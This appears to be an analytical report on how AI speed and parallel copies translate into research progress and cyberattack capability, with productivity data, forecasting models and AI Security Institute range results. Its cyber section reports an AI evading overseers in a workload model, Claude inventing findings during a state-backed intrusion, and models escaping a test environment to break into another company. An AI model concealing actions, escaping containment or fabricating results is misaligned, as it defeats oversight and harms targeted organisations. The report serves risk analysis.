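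Developers' output rose far less than their use of AI. Between July 2025 and April 2026, spending on Claude Code, the company's main AI programming tool, rose about 20-fold per developer, but pull requests per developer rose only about 1.7-fold.

The extra pull requests all needed review. The total number of pull requests had tripled, but the number of reviewers had grown by only half, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. The company dealt with this mainly by using AI reviewers, which removed part of the wait for human review. The share of pull requests that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share that an AI reviewed rose from about 19% to 84%. The share that received a written comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39% to about 21%.

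So far this hasn't caused obvious problems, since developers haven't had to undo a larger share of changes. But that measure misses many defects, and it can't show whether the code will be harder to maintain. The age of the code also limited the gains. Adopting AI raised output by 44% in projects started since 2022, but by only about 12% in older ones, an increase too uncertain to distinguish from zero.

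A pull request is still only a step towards a finished release. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) tracked the work of more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, through to finished releases. It compared developers who adopted AI tools with similar developers a year earlier. The table shows the combined effect of three generations of tools, from code autocompletion to agents that work alone.

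| Measure of output | Multiple of output without AI |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Commits (saved bundles of changes) | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.3 |

Coding activity, measured in commits, rose by 180%, but releases rose by only 30%. In four large app stores, Demirer and colleagues found more new apps overall but no increase in how much people used them.

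Their explanation is that each stage combines the output of the previous stage with human effort, such as review and design decisions, and neither can easily replace the other. They express this as an elasticity of substitution, which is zero if a stage needs its two inputs in fixed proportions and higher if one can stand in for the other. Their estimate is 0.25. In their model, if the previous stage's output grows without limit and human effort stays the same, a stage's output rises by at most a factor of

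(1 − θ)^(−1/3)

where θ is the percentage by which the stage's output rises when its input from the previous stage rises by 1%. If θ is 0.5, doubling the amount of code raises the next stage's output by 21%, and an unlimited amount of code raises it by only 26%. As in Amdahl's law, a limitless gain at one stage gives a limited gain overall. The model is pessimistic in one respect, because developers who spend less time writing code could spend more of it on the later stages.

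The figures don't prove that waiting for people caused the whole drop from 180% to 30%. Some of the extra code may have been longer than it needed to be, or not worth releasing. The data also leave out most software that companies write for their own use. Still, the figures are a good reason not to assume that a rise in code means an equal rise in finished software.

### Anthropic's figures for its own research

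*When AI builds itself* (2026) gives figures for AI research at Anthropic. The company's typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, though Anthropic calls this "almost certainly an overstatement" of the gain in productivity. The fourfold uplift from Mythos mentioned earlier comes from a poll of 130 research staff, who estimated their own output with and without AI. Anthropic expects the true figure to be somewhat lower.

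The 52-fold speed-up in the document measures how much faster an AI model made a program run, but it is easy to misread as the model's thinking speed. Anthropic gives each new model a program that trains a small AI model and asks the new model to make the program run as fast as possible. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the program run about three times faster on average. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview made it run about 52 times faster. The 52 is the program's old running time divided by its new one, so it would be the same whether Mythos had taken an hour or a month.

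A skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to make the program four times faster. Calculating a task speed-up would require knowing how long Mythos took to reach the same fourfold improvement. The result is better evidence of the quality of Mythos's work than of its speed. It is also relevant to the waiting share, because faster training programs shorten the wait for experiments. The gain on a company's main training programs would probably be much smaller, because engineers have already spent years optimising them.

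In another example from the document, a software upgrade had begun to crash tens of thousands of training jobs, and Claude found the cause and confirmed a fix in about two hours. Anthropic says this would normally take two to three days. If those are eight-hour working days, the task speed-up is 8 to 12.

Anthropic also tested whether its models could choose better next steps in research, the skill that the *AI 2027* forecast relied on. It collected 129 moments when a researcher had gone in an unhelpful direction and asked models what they would have done next. Mythos Preview's suggestion beat the researcher's choice 64% of the time. But Anthropic had selected moments when the researcher's choice left room for improvement, and another Claude model was the judge. The test is therefore better evidence of progress between models than of an advantage over people.

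None of this had transformed the overall pace of research by July 2026, when Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 5 did not cross its threshold for "dramatic AI-attributable acceleration" and was not close to replacing its research staff. Anthropic was judging its own work, and the evidence for such judgements can be thin. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* noted that Anthropic's assessment of an earlier model, Opus 4.6, rested mainly on a survey of 16 employees.

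Anthropic estimates that doubling its progress would take about a fortyfold uplift, which implies a much larger waiting share than "slow corporations" does. If the uplift means faster work and Amdahl's law is the whole explanation, the waiting share w is about 49%. A fourfold uplift would then speed up progress by a factor of about 1.6, and even infinitely fast staff would little more than double it. A 20-fold speedup in progress, Greenblatt and Lifland's best guess, would require a waiting share below 5% or researchers who learn far more from each experiment.

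## One fast thinker compared with many copies

Greenblatt and Lifland imagine a company, AutomatedCorp, with 200,000 AI researchers that each work 50 times faster than a person. Ten million researchers at human speed would supply the same number of hours of labour, but they would probably achieve much less. The labour multiplier (N × S) is the same in both cases, so it doesn't measure this difference.

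### Work that splits and work that doesn't

Suppose a land registry has two jobs. The first is to check 20,000 scanned deeds for missing signatures, which takes a clerk three minutes per deed. The second is to trace the ownership of one plot back through 40 sales. Each deed names the seller, and the clerk then has to find the deed by which that seller bought the plot, which takes half an hour each time.

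| Job | One clerk | 100 copies at human speed | One copy at 100 times human speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check 20,000 deeds | 1,000 h | 10 h | 10 h |
| Trace 40 sales | 20 h | 20 h | 12 min |

The checking splits cleanly, because no deed depends on another. The tracing is a chain of dependent steps, so 99 of the copies have nothing to do. (If each deed took a day to arrive from a paper archive, the trace would take 40 days either way.)

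A copy that runs 100 times as fast can do the work of 100 slow copies by switching between their tasks and giving each a hundredth of its time. The slow copies can't match the fast one when each step depends on the one before. So if quality is equal and switching adds no work, the fast copy does at least as well on any job. In practice switching does add work, because a language model that keeps the notes for 100 jobs in one text has more to read for every token than separate copies that each keep only their own notes.

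Extra workers can sometimes shorten a chain of steps by reorganising it. The 100 copies could first index all 20,000 deeds by the buyer's name. At three minutes a deed, this would take 1,000 hours of work, or ten hours for each copy. Each step of the trace would then be a one-minute lookup, and the whole job would take under 11 hours instead of 20.

### Shared context and duplicated effort

Most projects fall somewhere between the two jobs at the registry, and splitting a project among copies creates work that a lone worker doesn't have. A copy that takes over part of a project has to learn what the others have already found out. Suppose every copy spends one minute a day reading a report from each of the others. Each copy would read for 99 minutes a day if there were 100 copies, and for more than 16 hours if there were 1,000. Managers who pass on only what matters would reduce the reading,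 but each copy would know less about the rest of the project.

Starting every copy with the same memory helps only at first, because the copies drift apart once they begin work on different things.

Copies can also repeat each other's work. If 100 copies each choose one of 100 leads at random, they cover only about 63. A single fast worker remembers where it has looked and covers all 100. Identical copies may do worse than random choice because they tend to favour the same leads, much as METR's repeated runs tended to succeed or fail together. Assigning each copy a different lead solves the problem, but nobody can list all the leads for an open research question in advance.

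In his October 2026 essay *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, the futurist Naam finds that parallel agents solve many problems sooner but help much less with harder ones. He says the gains on those often shrink very quickly and may stop altogether, though he warns that few experiments exist. One would expect this if copies mostly supply more attempts, and a faster copy of the same system would have the same difficulty.

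### The usual model of extra workers

A common model puts all these losses into one number. It assumes that N workers make progress

N^λ

times as fast as one worker, where λ (lambda) is between 0 and 1. If λ is 1, the work splits perfectly. If λ is 0, extra workers add nothing.

As an illustration, Tom Davidson, who models how AI could accelerate AI research, has supposed that tripling the number of researchers makes progress 1.5 times as fast. Then 3^λ = 1.5, so λ is ln 1.5 / ln 3, or about 0.37.

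| Copies at human speed | Pace compared with one copy |
|---|---|
| 3 | 1.5 |
| 10 | 2.3 |
| 100 | 5.5 |
| 1,000 | 13 |
| 1,000,000 | 160 |

If the work never has to wait for anything, its pace rises in proportion to serial speed, so the combined formula for pace is S × N^λ. One copy at 100 times human speed works at 100 times the pace, while 100 copies at human speed reach only 5.5 times. Matching the fast copy would take about 260,000 copies at human speed.

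These results depend heavily on λ, which nobody has measured well. At 0.2, 100 copies would raise the pace 2.5 times, and at 0.6 they would raise it 16 times. A reader of *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, a paper that forecasts the effects of automating AI research, objected that it didn't justify its estimate of diminishing returns to parallel labour. The reader also worried that the formal presentation would make rough guesses look like evidence. One value can't fit all work, since in the registry λ is close to 1 for checking deeds and close to 0 for tracing a sale.

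Speed also has diminishing returns when researchers have to wait for experiments. In its reply to Anthropic's productivity estimate, Redwood Research guessed that speeding up the serial work of an AI company's staff about fivefold would double overall AI progress. By Davidson's figure, five times as many researchers would make progress 1.8 times as fast, which is nearly as much. The two estimates measure progress slightly differently, but speed may have only a small advantage over numbers when researchers are all waiting for the same chips.

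### Converting ability into copies

Davidson uses the same formula for quality. He asks how many average researchers would make progress as fast as one slightly better researcher, and treats the extra ability as extra copies. If an improvement of one standard deviation is worth as much as tripling the number of researchers, each further standard deviation triples the equivalent number again and multiplies the pace by another 1.5. A standard deviation measures how much people differ from the average. If abilities follow a bell curve, about one person in six is more than one standard deviation above it.

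The conversion works best for small differences. A researcher five standard deviations above average would count as 3^5, or 243, average researchers, and would raise the pace 7.6 times. The formula implies that about 500 average people could speed up a field tenfold, but Davidson accepts that it fails at the top of the range, where a supreme genius might achieve that speedup and no number of average people could.

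He defends the model by saying that it makes two unrealistic assumptions, which he hopes roughly cancel out. It treats greater ability as extra copies, and it assumes that extra copies keep helping without limit. Real copies wouldn't, but most of the "copies" in the model stand for ability, and further gains in ability might well keep helping. The model therefore depends on each extra standard deviation of ability giving the same 1.5-times gain far above the human range, where nobody has data.

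The true returns to ability could even grow there. A system cleverer than anyone before it might easily find many ideas that were nearly impossible for everyone else to find. Davidson found this argument interesting and suggested checking whether the returns to ability rise among the very best human researchers.

### Greenblatt's 20,000 fast researchers

In Redwood Research's *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?*, Ryan Greenblatt guesses that around the time AI can fully automate AI research, a company could run 20,000 instances at 50 times human speed. Each would be about as good as the tenth-best human AI research scientist. Multiplying the number of instances by their speed gives a labour multiplier of a million, and Greenblatt compares the system to a million top researchers who can "combine 50 people into 1 person who thinks 50x faster".

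The 50 comes from four estimates.

| Source of the advantage | Factor |
|---|---|
| Working all hours without getting tired | 3 |
| Direct speed | 5 |
| Better coordination | 2 |
| Varying the computing effort, or switching to a cheaper and faster model | 2 |

They multiply to 60, which Greenblatt rounded down, partly because he worried that he was overestimating.

Only the factor of 5 is clearly a serial speed-up. Working all hours also lets a chain of thought finish in a third of the calendar time, which brings the total to 15. Better coordination helps only when copies work as a group.

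The assumed speed makes a large difference. By the formula S × N^λ, with λ at 0.37 and no waiting, 20,000 copies at 50 times human speed would work at about 1,900 times the pace of one researcher. The same number of copies at 15 times human speed would reach about 580 times, and a million copies at human speed only about 160 times.

Greenblatt then asks what happens as the AI improves. He measures improvement in effective compute, the amount of extra computing power that would have produced the same gain without better algorithms. His guess is that each tenfold increase buys:

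- three times as many copies
- 1.25 times the speed
- a 20-fold improvement in rank within a profession, such as from the 2,000th-best engineer to the 100th-best

He thinks rank understates progress beyond the best humans, and prefers to count the gain in quality as about 1.2 standard deviations. One piece of evidence is that GPT-4 did about one standard deviation better than GPT-3.5 on exams designed for people, with perhaps 10 to 30 times the effective compute. His other comparisons gave one to six standard deviations per tenfold increase in effective compute.

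Davidson's conversion gives a rough estimate of this package's effect. Tripling the copies multiplies the pace of progress by 1.5, the extra speed multiplies it by 1.25, and the extra quality multiplies it by about 1.6, for a total of about 3. This assumes that a standard deviation means the same thing in both models. Davidson's own parameters implied that ten times the effective training compute makes researchers' progress four times faster. When he redid the calculation with a survey of AI researchers and Greenblatt's estimates, he got 2.2 times faster.

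Greenblatt's median guess is six such tenfold increases in the first year after full automation. The company would then have about 20 million copies, each running at 200 times human speed and roughly six standard deviations better than the best people. The number of copies would grow 1,000-fold that year, while their speed would grow only fourfold.

He calls the post speculative and warns that AI systems will probably have a very different mix of strengths and weaknesses from people. By the time a system matches top experts at a whole profession, it might be far beyond them at some parts of the work. Two systems that are both "as good as the tenth-best scientist" overall could therefore have very different strengths. He also thinks that in some fields, being far better than the best human may bring little extra benefit.

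### Steinhardt's forecast for 2030

In 2023 the machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt made a similar forecast in *What will GPT-2030 look like?*. He expected a leading model of 2030 to process words five times as fast as a person thinks, with a likely range of 0.5 to 20 times. He estimated that the company that trained it would have enough computing power for 1.8 million years of work at human speed, with a range of 400,000 to ten million years.

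Steinhardt reasoned that whoever trains a model already has the chips to run many copies of it. The computing power used to train GPT-3 in 2020 could have generated about 900 billion tokens. He estimated that humans think at 500 tokens a minute, which makes this about 3,400 years of thought. He expected a leading training run in 2030 to use 33,000 times as much computing power. Part of that increase would go into making each copy larger, so the years of thought would grow roughly with the square root of the increase, or about 180-fold. He added a factor of four because GPT-3 was larger than it should have been for the computing power used to train it. This came to about 2.5 million years, which he lowered to 1.8 million mainly because developers might run short of text.

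If 1.8 million copies run at five times human speed, they finish this work in 2.4 months. A person who works 2,000 hours a year needs more than four years to work as many hours as there are in one year, so it would take about 40 million people to finish as quickly.

The 2.4-month figure may be too optimistic, because it requires enough hardware to run nine million copies at human speed. Elsewhere in the forecast, Steinhardt estimates that the chips from a 1.2-year training run could run 1.5 million copies. Those chips would take 1.2 years to do the same work, unless the company bought more chips or had trained the model in a much shorter time.

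The speed estimate depends on what counts as a human thought. Steinhardt's figure for human thinking, 500 tokens a minute, corresponds to 380 words a minute, which is one study's estimate of how fast people think in abbreviated flashes. The same study put thinking at about 4,200 words a minute if every flash is written out as a full sentence. By that measure, the model he forecasts for 2030 would think at less than half human speed.

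**Exchanging copies for speed.** Steinhardt calculated that an operator could replace k³ copies with one copy that runs k² times faster. If k is 5, one copy running 25 times faster replaces 125 copies, and the total hours of work fall by four-fifths. If the rate of progress is proportional to S × N^λ, where S is speed and N is the number of copies, the exchange speeds up progress whenever λ is below two-thirds. With λ at 0.37, replacing the 125 copies makes progress about four times as fast.

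That exchange rate now looks too optimistic for ordinary chips. It implies that doubling the speed multiplies the cost per token by about 1.4. In Erdil's later model, which includes the delay between chips, the last doubling for Llama 3.1 405B multiplies it by more than 150. Operators can probably make the exchange cheaply at first, but not indefinitely.

Steinhardt didn't expect all these hours to be usable. He described the system as a "sped-up worker" rather than a "sped-up human", because it would fail at some tasks people find easy. It would also have to wait for experiments. He guessed it could run for only several human-equivalent days before it needed a reset or outside feedback. At five times human speed, it would reach that point after several hours. If 1.8 million copies each needed a person's attention every five hours, they would make 360,000 requests an hour.

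He expected copies to be unusually good at learning from each other because they share parameters. A central server could average what the copies had learned and update every one of them. A million copies learning at human speed would gain about 2,500 years of experience a day. Pooling their learning would make it easier to share context, but it wouldn't shorten a chain of dependent steps.

### Agents at work in 2026

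About 30,000 AI agents were doing research and engineering on Anthropic's main internal platform at any one time in August 2026, according to Soni's September Reuters report, *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*. That is more than Greenblatt's 20,000, but he was describing agents that could run AI research almost without people. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Claude wasn't fully autonomous in any area of research that Anthropic measured.

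Token rates have already passed Steinhardt's median. He puts human speed at 500 tokens a minute, so a model that writes 80 tokens a second is nearly ten times as fast as a person. If the 30,000 Anthropic agents all wrote at that rate without pause, they would equal about 290,000 copies at human speed, or a fifth of his 1.5 million. The true number must be lower, because agents spend part of their time waiting for tools. It also isn't a measure of how many copies Anthropic could run, since the company runs agents elsewhere and uses much of its computing power for training and for customers.

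By mid-October, more than two-thirds of OpenAI's researchers ran at least four agents at the same time, and over a tenth ran at least 16, according to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), a Russian press report on the company's figures. Agents ran for 5.7 workdays per researcher per day, up from 0.5. OpenAI counts eight hours of continuous running as a workday, so 5.7 workdays is equivalent to almost two agents running around the clock for each researcher.

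Running more agents doesn't make up for the tasks that agents can't do. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that agents succeed on their own at 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. They succeed at 79% of tasks that involve monitoring training runs, but at only 25% of those that involve writing code to run and serve models.

The company also asked research staff what they would give up to keep their coding agents for three months. The median answers, to separate questions, were 40% of their team's headcount and 30% of its computing power. By Davidson's figure, a team that loses 40% of its people slows down by only about 17%, so the headcount answer is consistent with a modest gain from the agents.

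The number of agents could soon grow much larger. *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming* (Li and Bye, 2026) estimates that the chips produced over the next two years could run tens to hundreds of millions of agents on today's most capable models. Davidson's figure suggests that 100 million agents all working on one research problem would progress only about 20 times as fast as Anthropic's 30,000. Unrelated jobs for different customers can be done independently, so the total output of agents doing them could grow almost in proportion to their number, as long as there were enough jobs that they could do.

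## Cyberattacks: what speed adds and what skill it assumes

A large cyberattack can take a team of skilled people thousands of hours. If an AI system could do that work, its labour multiplier (number of copies times serial speed-up) should indicate how soon it would finish. A simple model from 2023 applies this idea to the long, careful operations that state-linked hacking groups run against governments and infrastructure.

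### The workload model

The model starts from the attack workload, W, which is the number of hours of skilled human labour that an operation would need. It divides W by the number of copies, N, and by how many times faster than a person each copy works. It calls this speed V, which is the serial speed-up S under another name. The time the attack takes is then

T = W / (N × V)

The model puts W at 10,000 hours or more for a high-value target. It estimates 64,000 hours for SolarWinds, one of the most serious known espionage operations against the US government. A person working 2,000 hours a year would need five years to do 10,000 hours of work and 32 years to do 64,000.

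| Copies (N) | Speed (V) | Time for 10,000 hours of work | Time for 64,000 hours of work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 4 days | 27 days |
| 10 | 10 | 4 days | 27 days |
| 100 | 5 | 20 hours | 5 days |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 36 seconds | 4 minutes |

The full model also accounts for human oversight, which lengthens the attack because a system hiding the attack from its overseers can devote only a small share of its actions to it.

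The last row is implausible. SolarWinds lasted more than a year, and faster thinking could not have cut that to four minutes. The formula works only if the system has the same skills as the human team, copies and speed are interchangeable, and the attackers never have to wait. It also needs a reasonable estimate of W.

### How many hours a large attack takes

SolarWinds makes software that many organisations use to manage their networks. Attackers linked to the Russian state hid malicious code in an update, which gave them access to the systems of customers who installed it. The attackers were testing their code by October 2019, victims installed the update in spring 2020, and the operation was discovered that December. Technology executives later claimed that at least 1,000 engineers must have taken part. Their companies were among the victims, which gave them a reason to exaggerate, so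 the model uses a lower figure of 200 people working 40 hours a week for eight weeks, or 64,000 hours in total.

The minimum of 10,000 hours rests on less evidence. It is partly a guess at how long a group would need to assemble the worldwide network of computers that such attacks use.

Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI*, asked ten security experts at Google about 13 major attacks since 2010. For each phase of an attack, the experts estimated how many days a typical Google security specialist would need to repeat that phase without AI. The researchers converted the days into dollars at $500,000 a year. Converted back at 2,000 hours a year, their averages add up to about 3,300 hours per attack.

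Most of that comes from SolarWinds. Excluding it from the average for the final phase, when attackers do what they came to do, reduces the total to about 1,300 hours. By the same figures, the final phase of SolarWinds alone would take about 26,000 hours. The model's 64,000 hours therefore looks like the right order of magnitude for SolarWinds, but 10,000 looks high for a typical famous attack.

Repeating a known attack is easier than inventing one, though. The survey implies that preparing the tools for all 13 attacks would take under 11,000 hours in total. One of the 13 was Stuxnet, a program that sabotaged Iranian nuclear equipment. By another estimate, ten engineers spent two to three years writing Stuxnet alone, or 40,000 to 60,000 hours.

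W could therefore be several times too high or too low. An error in W changes T by the same factor, which is less serious than a missing skill or a long wait.

### Whether the system has the skills

The model assumes that each copy has roughly the same mix of abilities as a person. The rationale is that a narrower mix wouldn't be enough for a large, open-ended operation in which the attacker has to keep outwitting human defenders. The model ignores the difference between an ordinary person and a skilled hacker, on the grounds that some number of ordinary people could replace one expert. If that number were five, the 10,000 hours would become 50,000, and 100 copies at five times human speed would need 100 hours instead of 20.

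But there may be no such number. Suppose the same 100 copies can do nine-tenths of the work as well as an expert and can't do the rest at all. They finish their 9,000 hours in 18 hours. People have to do the other 1,000 hours, which takes a team of ten experts two and a half weeks. Doubling the speed of every copy saves nine hours. If the group behind the attack has no experts, the operation fails and T is undefined, just as the task speed-up is undefined for a task that a system can't do.

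Current systems have uneven abilities, so this case is more realistic than one in which every copy is a slightly weaker hacker. The model's formula needs a separate W for each kind of skill, and some of these values may be infinite.

### When copies can replace speed

The formula gives the same four days for one copy at 100 times human speed, ten copies at ten times human speed and 100 copies at human speed. But much of the work inside a single network has to be done in order, because what an intruder finds on one machine determines where to go next. Extra copies therefore help about as little as they did with tracing the sales of one plot at the land registry.

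Parallel copies help much more when there are many targets. Suppose a group has 30 targets, and each needs a chain of work that would take a person 20 hours. Thirty copies at human speed finish all of them in 20 hours. One copy at 30 times human speed also takes 20 hours in total, but it spends only 40 minutes in each network instead of 20 hours, so the defenders have far less time to notice it.

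The formula overstates the workload of a single very fast copy in one respect. The 64,000 hours for SolarWinds include whatever time the 200 people spent briefing each other and passing on work, which a single copy would not need to do.

### What an attacker has to wait for

Cyberattacks involve less waiting than most large projects. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a 2026 guide from the Washington think tank CSIS, points out that entire operations take place online, whereas a laboratory experiment designed by an AI system still requires materials. But attackers have to wait for people and for the organisations they target.

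Rodriguez and colleagues divide an attack into seven phases, following a scheme from the defence company Lockheed Martin. The table gives each phase's average share of the labour in their survey. The last column is a rough judgement of what limits each phase.

| Phase | Share of labour | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Learning about the target | 19% | Thinking, and how much the target reveals |
| Preparing the tools | 36% | Skill, then thinking |
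| Getting the tools to the target | 8% | The target's behaviour |
| Exploiting a weakness | 10% | Skill |
| Securing continued access | 3% | Skill, and the target's defences |
| Directing the tools from outside | 6% | Thinking, and the need to stay unnoticed |
| Carrying out the aim | 18% | The target's behaviour, and the aim itself |

Learning about the target and preparing the tools account for 55% of the labour. If an AI system did this part 25 times faster and left the rest to people, the total labour would fall by a little more than half.

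These are shares of labour, which can be very different from shares of calendar time. Getting the tools to the target takes only 8% of the labour, but it may involve weeks of waiting for somebody to install an update or answer a message. An attacker who thinks 100 times faster can prepare the message sooner but still has to wait for someone to read it.

An attacker's goal can also force it to wait. An attacker that plans to sabotage a system during a crisis has to wait for the crisis to begin. A spy agency that wants to read a company's annual accounts before publication might gain access in an hour, but it then has to wait for the accountants to write them.

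The SolarWinds operation ran for about 61 weeks from the tests to its discovery. On the model's assumption, each attacker worked for only eight of those weeks. If the rest had been unavoidable waiting, infinitely fast attackers would have sped up the operation by a factor of only about 1.15. That figure understates the benefit of speed, because the attackers spent months inside the victims' networks collecting information, which was the purpose of the operation. A faster team would have started collecting earlier and read the material sooner. For espionage of this kind, the time until the attackers first get something useful is a better measure of progress than the length of the whole operation.

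### Capability uplift and throughput uplift

Rodriguez and colleagues separate two ways in which AI can help an attacker. Capability uplift improves the attacker's skills, so that more people can launch sophisticated attacks. Throughput uplift increases the scale and speed of attacks. (They list the new risks from autonomous systems separately.)

In the workload model, throughput uplift is an increase in N × V. The attacker could already do the work, but now finishes it sooner or attacks more targets in the same time. Capability uplift lets the attacker complete an operation that they couldn't have completed without it in any amount of time.

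The difference depends on who the attacker is. A criminal gang of ten skilled people would have to work full-time for about six months to supply 10,000 hours, and few gangs can go without income for that long. If AI agents did nine-tenths of the work, the gang would need less than three weeks. This is throughput uplift for each member, because none of them has learned anything new. For the gang as a whole it is close to capability uplift, because the gang can now run an operation it could not have funded before. CSIS makes a similar point about AI in general, that the same model can add very little to a state that already has experts and equipment, and a lot to a group that lacks one particular thing. It recommends asking which bottleneck a model removes for a given attacker, and then measuring the change in speed, scale, reliability, concealment and required expertise.

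In an early study, Rodriguez and colleagues concluded that AI mainly increased attackers' speed and scale and didn't yet give them breakthrough abilities. They tested an experimental version of Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash on 50 unpublished hacking exercises, with up to 30 commands for each. It solved 11, including six of the ten easiest and one of the 12 hardest. It often made small errors in commands, fell back on generic strategies or repeated slight variations of something that had already failed.

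That conclusion is now out of date. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, from the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports that this Anthropic model solved 73% of the institute's expert-level exercises in spring 2026. No model had solved any exercise at that level before April 2025. The exercises differ from Google's, so the scores aren't comparable, but a system that solves most expert-level problems supplies skill as well as speed. *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, from the American research organisation RAND, argues in its title that AI gives novices capabilities they lacked.

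### A simulated attack with 32 steps

AISI built simulated networks, which it calls ranges, to test whether an AI system can link many steps together, because separate exercises don't show this. The main range, "The Last Ones", imitates a company's network. The attack takes 32 steps, from exploring the network to controlling all of it, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours.

Claude Opus 4.6 completed an average of 16 steps. Mythos Preview averaged 22 and was the first model to finish, in three of its ten attempts. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, from May 2026, reports that a newer version of Mythos Preview finished in six of ten attempts and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in three of ten. Because errors compound over a chain of steps, going from three finishes to six requires raising the success rate per step only from about 96% to about 98%, if every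 step is equally hard.

The newer version also completed a second range, which simulates an attack on an industrial control system, in three of ten attempts. The earlier version had failed every time because it got stuck on the office computers and never reached the industrial part, so its failure gave little information about its skill with industrial equipment.

AISI reports how many tokens the agents used, not how long they ran. Each attempt could use up to 100 million tokens. Writing that many would take about two weeks at 80 tokens a second, a typical rate for the best models, but an agent usually reads far more than it writes, and reading is much faster. In the human expert's 20 hours, a model could write about 5.8 million tokens at that rate. A model that used its whole budget would therefore finish sooner than the expert only if it wrote less than about 6% of the tokens, and time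 spent reading and waiting for tools would lower that limit further.

AISI's narrower tests allow a firmer estimate. Six of the tasks take human experts eight to 12 hours, though AISI has timed few people on them. Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt, using at most 2.5 million tokens each time. Even if it had written all those tokens itself, at 80 a second, that would have taken less than nine hours. So unless slow tools delayed it, it was at worst about as fast as the experts on these tasks, and probably much faster.

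The result may not hold for other kinds of hacking because, as AISI notes, AI struggles with some tasks that people do quickly, but easily completes others that people find hard.

*Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* (2026) compared seven models on the two ranges, using different numbers of tokens. Each tenfold increase in tokens added roughly the same amount of progress, and the researchers saw no plateau. Mythos Preview was also still improving when it reached the limit of 100 million tokens.

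An attacker that runs ten times faster can use ten times as many tokens before a deadline, and on these ranges that would take it further. But the gain from each extra token shrinks, and nobody knows where the gains level off. In AISI's results, a better model made more difference than a larger budget for a weaker one. Opus 4.6 never finished, even with the same 100 million tokens as the better model.

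In these ranges, the agents start with access to the network, so they skip the phase that depends most on the target's behaviour. Nobody defends the network, and agents aren't penalised for setting off alarms. AISI concludes that Mythos Preview can attack small, weakly defended networks once it is inside, but that the results don't show whether it could attack well-defended ones.

The absence of defenders matters most for repeated attempts. If a system finishes three times in ten and each attempt is independent, nine attempts give it about a 96% chance of finishing at least once. On a range, those attempts require only computing, but in a real network the first failure may alert the defenders, who can then close off the route for the other eight. RAND also calls for tests with active defenders.

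The range is also much smaller than a state-level operation, since twenty hours is one five-hundredth of the workload model's minimum for one. Multiplying a result on the range by 500 would assume that a long operation is a series of short ones, with no need to remember what happened weeks ago or to revise plans when the target changes.

RAND observed one AI model saving time and money by using progress that a different model had already made on the same system. This makes W less certain, because a later attacker's workload can be much smaller than the first attacker's, even if neither has become any faster.

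### Fast requests and invented findings

In November 2025, Anthropic described a hacking operation it had discovered two months earlier. A group probably backed by the Chinese state was using Anthropic's programming tool, Claude Code, against about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies. Anthropic estimated that the AI did 80 to 90% of the hands-on work, and people stepped in at a handful of decision points. Only a few of the attempted break-ins succeeded.

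At its peak, the system made thousands of requests, often several a second, which no human team could match. This rate measures throughput and gives little idea of how quickly any one copy of the model could reason through a problem. At 80 tokens a second, a model takes more than a second to write a 100-token request, so several requests a second suggest that a number of copies were working at once, or that the AI ran ordinary programs that sent requests in bulk.

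According to Anthropic, Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes invented them. It claimed to have login details that didn't work, and it presented publicly available information as a discovery. The attackers had to check its results, and Anthropic described this as an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

Checking a system's findings can take up much of the time its speed saves. If a system reports 200 findings in an hour and a person needs ten minutes to check each one, the checking takes about 33 hours. A system ten times faster would report them in six minutes, but checking them would take just as long. Inventing fewer findings would save more time, as would a system's ability to test them itself. Login details are simple to test, but deciding whether a document is important takes judgement.

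Even without the checking, the people in the operation limit its speed. If their 10 to 20% of the work took as long as it would without AI, Amdahl's law would cap the overall speed-up at five to ten times. Anthropic's percentages are estimates of effort, so this is only a rough guide, but it shows why attackers would want to remove people from the remaining decisions.

### Highly autonomous agents

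In 2026, some researchers introduced the term "highly autonomous cyber-capable agent", or HACCA, for an AI system that could plan and carry out attacks on well-defended networks for weeks or months without continuous human oversight. Such a system would need the skills of an organisation as well as those of a hacker. It would have to obtain computing power and money, coordinate its copies, avoid detection and adapt when defenders respond.

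The definition's minimum standard is an operation on the scale of ten experienced hackers working for several months with up to $1 million. Ten people work about 5,200 hours in three months, which is half the workload model's minimum. Criminal groups already operate at this level, so the definition requires less than an attack like SolarWinds. However, it requires one system to have all of the skills, whereas the workload model assumes them.

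No system met the definition when the researchers proposed it. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a test environment during a cyber evaluation and broken into systems at another AI company, Hugging Face. CSIS calls the incident an early example of significant capabilities combined with loss of control.

Part of the worry about HACCAs is that they could act in seconds where people need minutes, run day and night, and do the work of hundreds or thousands of people at once. But forecasts of when they might arrive rely on time horizons, which don't measure speed. One rough extrapolation from early 2026 set the target at a time horizon of one working month with a 50% success rate. Trends in software tasks pointed to late 2028, and AISI's trend in cyber tasks pointed to the second quarter of 2030, assuming the horizon doubles every eight months.

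AISI had lowered its estimate of the doubling time to 4.7 months by February 2026, and both Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then beat that trend. With a doubling time of 4.7 months, the second date moves to about spring 2028. (The newer figure is for an 80% success rate, so the two don't match exactly.)

The extrapolation also depends on the tests covering the right skills. AISI's narrow tests measure skills such as analysing a program or finding a weakness in a website, but not staying hidden for months, coordinating many copies or changing strategy against an active opponent. A HACCA would need all of these skills, so the slowest to improve would determine when one becomes possible.

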